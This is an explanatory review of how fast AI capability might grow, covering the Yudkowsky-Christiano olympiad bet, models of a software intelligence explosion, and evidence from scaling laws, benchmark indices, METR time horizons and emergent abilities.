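Yudkowsky and Christiano had great trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable quantity, but Yudkowsky said he knew little about what would happen before the final phase. Their forecasts for the next few years tended to match each other's and those of any good forecaster.

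Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In early 2022, Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a probability below 8 percent that an AI would be able to win a gold medal in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent.

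In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold that month. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

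Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result favours Yudkowsky only to the extent that he thought it less unlikely. Taking their forecasts as 16 and 8 percent, the strength of the evidence is

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

Someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky two-to-one odds of having the better model. A commenter on the bet thought even this was far too big an update, because neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

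He had nevertheless written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. That is close to the effect of one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds and would raise 30 percent to about 46 percent. He also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Luck mattered too, since solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold and the AI had four yearly chances.

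The gold medal fits both views. A Google DeepMind system had already reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, so a slightly worse version did come first. But that system was specialised for mathematics, and Wei said that OpenAI had not relied on a narrow method. Although the medal results improved steadily, a general-purpose model overtook a specialised one within a year.

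## The case that steady progress can still be very fast

A takeoff could last only months even if AI improves smoothly and chip production doesn't speed up. People who make this case accept the scaling curves and the limits on chips, power and text, but they expect better algorithms to replace extra inputs. Human researchers have found most of the algorithmic improvements so far, and AI researchers might work much faster.

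In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three ways this could happen: AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or build more chips. Software has the shortest delays, because training a leading model takes about three months, while manufacturing chips to a new design takes many months and building a new factory takes years. A *software intelligence explosion* is self-sustaining acceleration from better software on fixed hardware.

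### How AI could improve on the same chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the software loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). By software they mean everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools. The loop has four steps:

1. A company trains an AI that can do all the work of its researchers. Training takes far more compute than running one copy, so the same chips can then run a huge number of copies.
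2. The copies do AI research and find better algorithms.
3. The company uses these algorithms to run more copies on the same chips, or to make the copies faster or more capable.
4. The improved workforce does more research, and the loop starts again.

In early 2025, the chips needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. However, the first AIs to match human researchers might need a lot of computing time. If they had to think for thousands of seconds to do one second of an expert's work, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better algorithms would then reduce the computing time needed.

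They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. In Naam's much weaker loop, AI does only part of the research.

The time it takes to train new models could still slow the loop. Eth and Davidson argue that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last, so they think retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. A shortage of compute for experiments may be a harder problem.

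### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that a feedback loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The world economy uses some of its output to build more machines, but this alone does not make its growth speed up. In AI research, the workforce grows with every improvement, but the next improvement is also harder to find.

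Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

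Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two AIs finish them in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps requiring half again as many papers as the last, the next one takes a little over a month. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, so all of them together take no more than eight months, however many there are.

The *returns to research*, r, measure which of these forces is stronger. This is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software doubles when it improves enough to raise AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. The value of r is about 0.6 in the slowing example and about 1.7 in the accelerating one.

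To double software, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the effort needed for each successive doubling grows by the same factor. Suppose research labour grows in proportion to software and researchers working in parallel waste no effort. The workforce is then twice as large for each doubling, so the time changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes four months, the results are:

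| r | Effort compared with the previous doubling | Time compared with the previous doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 19% longer | 98 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 40 months |
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 13% shorter | 23 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. With r at 1.25, the second thousandfold gain takes about six months and the third about six weeks. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within 4 / (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months. Software can't improve forever, so progress must hit some limit before then. With r at 0.8, progress doesn't run away like this, and the first thousandfold gain takes about eight years.

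A value of r below one does not guarantee a slow takeoff, because the loop could start very fast. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Leading developers now gain roughly that much in a year from more compute and better algorithms combined. In the example, the gain would come from software alone, at a time when AI could already do all AI research. If far superhuman AI required only a thirtyfold improvement, the loop could produce it within the year even while slowing down.

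Better chips could also keep progress accelerating if software improvements alone did not. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50 percent. Its estimate rises to about 75 percent if AI also designs the chips, and to 90 percent if robots build the factories too. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Acceleration that depended on factories would take longer to start, which is close to the view that Cotra labels slow.

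### Why the loop needs no sudden jump

Crossing the dividing line at r = 1 makes little difference at first, unlike crossing Yudkowsky's threshold, where a tiny change separates almost no effect from an explosion. With r at 0.95, each doubling takes about 4 percent longer than the last, and with r at 1.05 it takes about 3 percent less time. After ten doublings, the next one takes 44 percent longer than the first in one case and 28 percent less time in the other. The two paths eventually end up far apart, without a sudden jump in either.

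Eth and Davidson's argument requires only ordinary software improvements, each of which helps AI find the next. They say explicitly that it does not depend on discontinuous progress.

The regularity of deep learning might even speed up the loop. If AI researchers can reliably predict how large models will behave from small ones, they can test many ideas with little compute and save large training runs for the best ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Anyone who cites smooth scaling as a reason to expect a slow takeoff also has to account for this possible speedup.

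### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, estimates how far the loop could go. Their model starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the company's compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks. The results depend mainly on the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the room left for software to improve.

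The company has 900 times as much research labour, but progress does not become 900 times as fast because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and all need compute for experiments. A simple economic model gave a speed-up of about 15 times. Five AI researchers' answers implied 10 or 28 times, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times with a median of 8, partly because weaker AIs would already have found many of the easy improvements.

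They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. That gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up, at least for a while. In the model, r then falls steadily as software approaches its limit. With the median values, progress speeds up at first, then starts to slow once training efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude.

They assumed that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching that limit. They started from the human brain, which they estimated uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, matching the brain's learning efficiency would reduce training compute by four orders of magnitude. They allowed for a reduction of two to six orders of magnitude.

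The other four to ten orders of magnitude come from ways AI might learn better than people do. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens for each parameter, whereas the brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses and takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. If the brain follows a similar scaling law, it gets far less data than is ideal for its size. AI could also learn from better material, and copies of an AI could share what they know more directly than people can through speech. Davidson and Houlden, like Byrnes, take human learning as evidence that much more efficient methods are possible, but in their model AI reaches those methods through a long series of improvements.

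They ran the model many times with different values for each quantity. It gave about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. For progress within four months, the chances were about 40 percent for at least three years' worth and about 10 percent for at least ten.

A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in effective compute, which they took as the recent pace from hardware and software combined. Three years of progress is a thousandfold increase, which they compare to the step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They credited software with half of past progress, so producing that increase through software alone would take six years' worth of software improvement at the old pace. If a thousandfold increase is enough to go from human-level to far superhuman AI, their model gives about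 a 40 percent chance that the takeoff lasts four months or less once AI has automated the research.

The limit on software is the least certain of these estimates. Davidson and Houlden admit that it involves a lot of guesswork and that the gains would be much larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that training a model as good as GPT-2 became a hundred times more efficient in three years, but found no examples of much bigger gains. This uncertainty matters most for the ten-year figure, because even the lowest limit Davidson and Houlden considered leaves room for six years of progress. In 2025, Ege Erdil and his co-author Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

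The waste in parallel work also makes a large difference to the speed. Davidson and Houlden's formula for the change in doubling time is

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. Their median for p is 0.3, which means that doubling the workforce makes progress only about 23 percent faster. In the earlier example with r at 1.25, each doubling would then take 4 percent less time than the last instead of 13 percent. The first thousandfold gain would take 33 months instead of 23, and the runaway point would move from 31 months to more than eight years. Accelerating progress can therefore still produce a slow takeoff if it starts at a moderate pace. In Davidson and Houlden's median case most of the speed comes from the start, because an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time from three months to about eleven days.

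### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, used to doubt that automated research would bring a fast takeoff. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called it "super implausible" that automated researchers could work out how to build AGI while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. Less than a year later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

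Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026 an AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics as well as solve problems, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, which it can test directly. He gives the example of the transformer, published in 2017. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A tireless AI that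 combined existing ideas and tested them might find many such improvements without any new theory.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which originally took about six years, into one year. His forecast falls between the three and ten years of progress in one year that Davidson and Houlden considered.

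The step from AI research to everything else is the part of the argument most open to dispute. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people with long timelines mainly dispute this step, because AI may need data from other fields that AI research cannot supply. METR's November report on Anthropic does not settle this because it covers only the automation of AI research.

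Patel concedes that data is a big part of AI progress. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers found better ways to filter and generate text, and AI could take over that work without being an expert in anything else. This argument is good for skills that people have written about at length. But text records much less of what a surgeon or a factory manager learns on the job, and AI might have to gather that experience only as fast as the work can be done.

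## How well performance can be predicted from scale

The first premise of the argument for a slow takeoff holds better for some measures of capability than for others. Loss follows simple formulas over very wide ranges of compute, while scores on individual tasks are much less regular. Measures that combine many tasks have risen at a fairly constant rate, but that rate increased in 2024.

### Formulas for loss

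In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They found that loss followed a *power law*, which means that multiplying an input by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. When compute is the only limit, their law is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so every tenfold increase lowers it by 11 percent. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, so doubling the parameters lowered loss by about 5 percent and doubling the data by about 6 percent. The network's shape hardly mattered. Its ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect.

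These laws fitted the data well but still misled developers. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers then built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this was far too little text for models of that size. They traced the error partly to the earlier experiments' use of the same schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) regardless of the length of the training run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

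Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can always know which word comes next. The other two terms are the extra loss from a model of limited size and from a limited amount of training. Developers can reduce only these two. For Chinchilla, and for a model with ten times as many parameters and tokens, the formula gives:

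| | Chinchilla | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A hundred times as much compute roughly halves the reducible loss, but total loss falls by only 6 percent.

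The published numbers turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The corrected formula implies that the ideal training run uses about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the old formula implied about 70.

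With the corrected formula, a hundredfold increase in compute reduces the reducible loss in the example from 0.16 to 0.07, which looks like a slightly better return than before. The estimate of the lowest possible loss changed more, rising from 1.69 to 1.82, about as much as the gain from a hundredfold increase under the old formula. Researchers therefore know the slope of the curve near existing models better than they know the loss at which it levels off.

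*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 re-analysis, explains why its results do not change the practical advice. When the exponents for parameters and data are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly depends on the compute budget. With the corrected exponents, a hundredfold increase in compute changes that ratio by only about a tenth.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a very accurate forecast of loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

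Other forecasts have done worse. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original training runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts the loss of high-compute runs poorly when fitted only to low-compute ones. The errors grow with the gap in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight curve in their data, which made projections from very small models differ from those based on larger ones. OpenAI may have done better because it was predicting a single series of models that it had tuned to scale smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one range to another.

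### What a small fall in loss is worth

Toby Ord argued in January 2025 that the scaling laws show extremely poor returns. He defined accuracy as one divided by loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, the compute required then grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, and doubling accuracy takes

2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

times as much compute. Computer scientists rarely see powers above three in problems they consider tractable. Ord adds that better algorithms have not changed this relationship. They reduce the cost of reaching any given accuracy by some factor each year, but the next doubling still costs a million times more than the last.

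Ord's number depends on measuring loss from zero. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because 1.69 of it is irreducible. Halving the other 0.25 requires only a hundredfold increase in compute, which would take about 16 months at the recent growth rate of effective compute.

A small fall in loss can also make a big difference to what a model can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in fifty is the result of a calculation or the crucial step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability it gives these tokens from 1 percent to 90 percent. If nothing else changes, average loss falls by

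ln(0.90 / 0.01) / 50 ≈ 0.09

which is about three quarters of the gain in the Chinchilla example. The first model almost always gets the crucial step wrong, and the second almost always gets it right. Real improvements are spread over more tokens than this, but the average alone doesn't reveal how.

Ord accepts that scaling has produced impressive systems. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again, and each was clearly better than the last. He also points out that income might grow much faster than accuracy, since an AI able to replace half of human labour could repay a huge training bill. Poor returns in accuracy would therefore slow a takeoff only if developers ran out of money, chips or power before reaching such a system. Like Byrnes, he suspects that much more efficient methods exist.

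Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different objection in 2024. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, which users hardly care about. Researchers often express this as *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the Chinchilla example it falls from 6.9 to 6.1, roughly as if the model were choosing among six equally likely tokens instead of seven. Users care about new abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no law governs when these appear or whether they will keep appearing. A trend can also end without warning, as the rise in processor clock speeds did in the 2000s.

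They are right about what the formulas measure, but loss is related to usefulness. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that pretraining loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even across different model sizes and designs. But developers don't keep the data the same for long, as Patel and Han's comparison showed. And even if two models with equal loss always had equal abilities, that would not be enough to predict which abilities a model would have at a loss that no model has yet reached.

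### Forecasting scores on single tasks

Researchers usually forecast a task score by fitting one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to the score, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. The fitted curves apply only to the model family and benchmark used, so researchers have to fit new curves for each new benchmark.

OpenAI tried a more direct method for GPT-4, predicting its performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. On the problems OpenAI studied, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power law as compute increased. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did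 worse than expected on the easiest group.

OpenAI could extrapolate a pass rate only if it could measure one in the small models, so it restricted the analysis to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. This limitation matters for takeoff because the method could not have predicted the first success on a problem that smaller models never solved. OpenAI also reported that a trend reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did far better than any of them.

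Such irregularities are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 percent). On the other 28, as loss fell, performance got worse, improved and then declined, fluctuated too much to forecast, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Some of this disorder comes from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, although both trained models on the same text. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better experiments might therefore raise the figure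 of 39 percent. For now, a smooth trend on a task may not survive a small change in the test.

Forecasts also become less reliable as the gap in compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how well low-compute models predict a high-compute model's pass rate on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful when the low-compute models had at least about a hundredth of the high-compute model's compute, and unreliable when they had less. At recent rates, leading developers take about three years to increase training compute a hundredfold. If a takeoff compressed that much progress into a few months, the forecasts would reach only a few months ahead.

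Newer methods have reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict how a model's scores will change, without assuming that they follow a particular curve. The network uses the model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens, which contain information that the average hides. Its mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on families of models outside its training data. However, the network was trained on openly available models, so its results don't show how well it would predict an ability that none of them has. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested earlier forecasting methods on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

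Post-training adds further uncertainty because it can change scores greatly without changing pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore forecasts the best score developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. The best score is more relevant to takeoff, which depends on the best systems.

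### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and pretraining loss does not measure that progress. A model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Performance is scored as a pass rate, which can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't follow a simple power law for long.

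Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted well. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one AI chip. If R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A the ceiling, the pass rate after compute C is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where M is the compute at which half of the possible gain has arrived, and B sets how steep the curve is. Take a made-up model that starts at 20 percent, with a ceiling of 60 percent, M at 10,000 GPU-hours and B at 1. It reaches 40 percent after 10,000 GPU-hours and 56 percent after 100,000. Another 900,000 GPU-hours would add only about three more points.

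Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, and some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings. A plateau in reinforcement learning may therefore mean only that one method has reached its ceiling.

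That study's test problems came from the same collection as its training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) also tested forecasts on other kinds of task. They trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all the tests, but much less so for coding and planning.

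Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps the two were often almost indistinguishable, so the early data could not show which model would plateau. Afterwards the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the other model began to level off.

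These forecasts cover a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a ten-thousandfold increase. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. A forecast that holds for one doubling would have covered less than a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

### The capability index and the time horizon

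Single benchmarks are also poor measures of long-term progress, because models soon get nearly everything right and their scores stop rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to avoid this. It uses *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. In its usual form, the expected score is

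score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

where k measures how sharply the test separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Models that have taken several tests link the scale together. If an old model and a newer one both took an easy test, and the newer one and a third model both took a hard test, the index can compare the first model with the third.

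Epoch AI estimates models' ability from more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). The calculation uses no information about release dates or compute, so it does not force progress to look steady. Even so, Epoch AI found that estimated ability rose roughly linearly over time.

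The line has since become steeper. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take two and a half years at the old rate and 16 months at the new one. Epoch AI connects the change with reinforcement learning and the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these, o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way.

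The date of the change is less certain than its direction. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Progress before the change was also not especially smooth. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, so the best score did not rise for much of the period with the slower slope. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The fourth is based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and has little data from before reasoning models.

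A point on the index has no meaning outside it, so a steady gain of 15 points a year doesn't necessarily mean a steady gain in usefulness. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

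If the horizon is h and a task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, a model has a 67 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is half an hour. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the AI runs. AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than people do.

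Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If growth had been perfectly steady, the doubling time would be the same in all three rows. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. But growth also accelerated on the old tasks, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

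By mid-2026 the best models were almost too capable for METR's time-horizon measure. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend is therefore uncertain for the most capable models, where it would be most informative about a takeoff.

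The faster growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that it came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which was a small part of training costs at first. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used less than 4 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer starting from that level can increase reinforcement learning tenfold for a modest rise in total cost, but can't do so many times. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning became a large share of spending. If this is right, part of the growth in 2024 and 2025 was a one-time gain, and extrapolating from those years would overestimate the speed of takeoff.

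### How averages hide jumps

A combined measure can rise smoothly even if every ability in it appears suddenly. Suppose AI always fails each of 100 tasks until training compute passes that task's threshold, and always succeeds after that. If the thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale across ten orders of magnitude of compute, each tenfold increase adds ten tasks and raises the average score by ten percentage points. A forecaster could then predict the next average almost perfectly without knowing which ten tasks AI would learn next.

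METR's data contain a milder version of this pattern. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The smooth curve averages over many tasks that the model can either do reliably or not do at all.

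If many abilities depended on one missing skill and arrived with it, the average would jump too. The fairly smooth trends in the index and the time horizon are evidence that this has not happened on a large scale so far. They are much weaker evidence about any single ability, such as running a research project without human help. That ability could arrive suddenly and raise the average by only a point or two, even if it started a takeoff.

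## Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

The idea that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow became prominent in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a chart of scores against training compute, such an ability appears as a flat line at the level of random guessing, followed by a steep rise.

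"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" compiles results for the GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM model families. In these tests, a model sees one or more worked examples in its prompt and then answers a new question, without further training. One test covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then did far better. LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP, five times as much, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task.

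Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models were trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP and did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's basic design might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly similar design, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored well above chance, which showed that the earlier failure to improve with scale was not a permanent limit.

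But these charts have few points. The second-largest PaLM model used roughly an eighth as much compute as the largest. At recent rates, developers take 14 to 18 months to increase training compute eightfold, so a score that rose gradually over more than a year could look like a sudden jump on them.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 three Stanford researchers argued that many of the jumps came from the way people scored the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, began with tests that give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability

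p^L

For a ten-digit answer this gives:

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model goes from getting five of ten digits right on average to nine, its chance of a perfect answer rises about 350-fold. On a test with 100 questions, the five-digit model would score zero about 90% of the time, so it would seem to have no ability even though it gets half the digits right. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones.

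*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only perfect answers counted, scores jumped as the models got larger. Scores improved smoothly when the same answers were graded by *edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them. A larger set of test questions also showed that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance.

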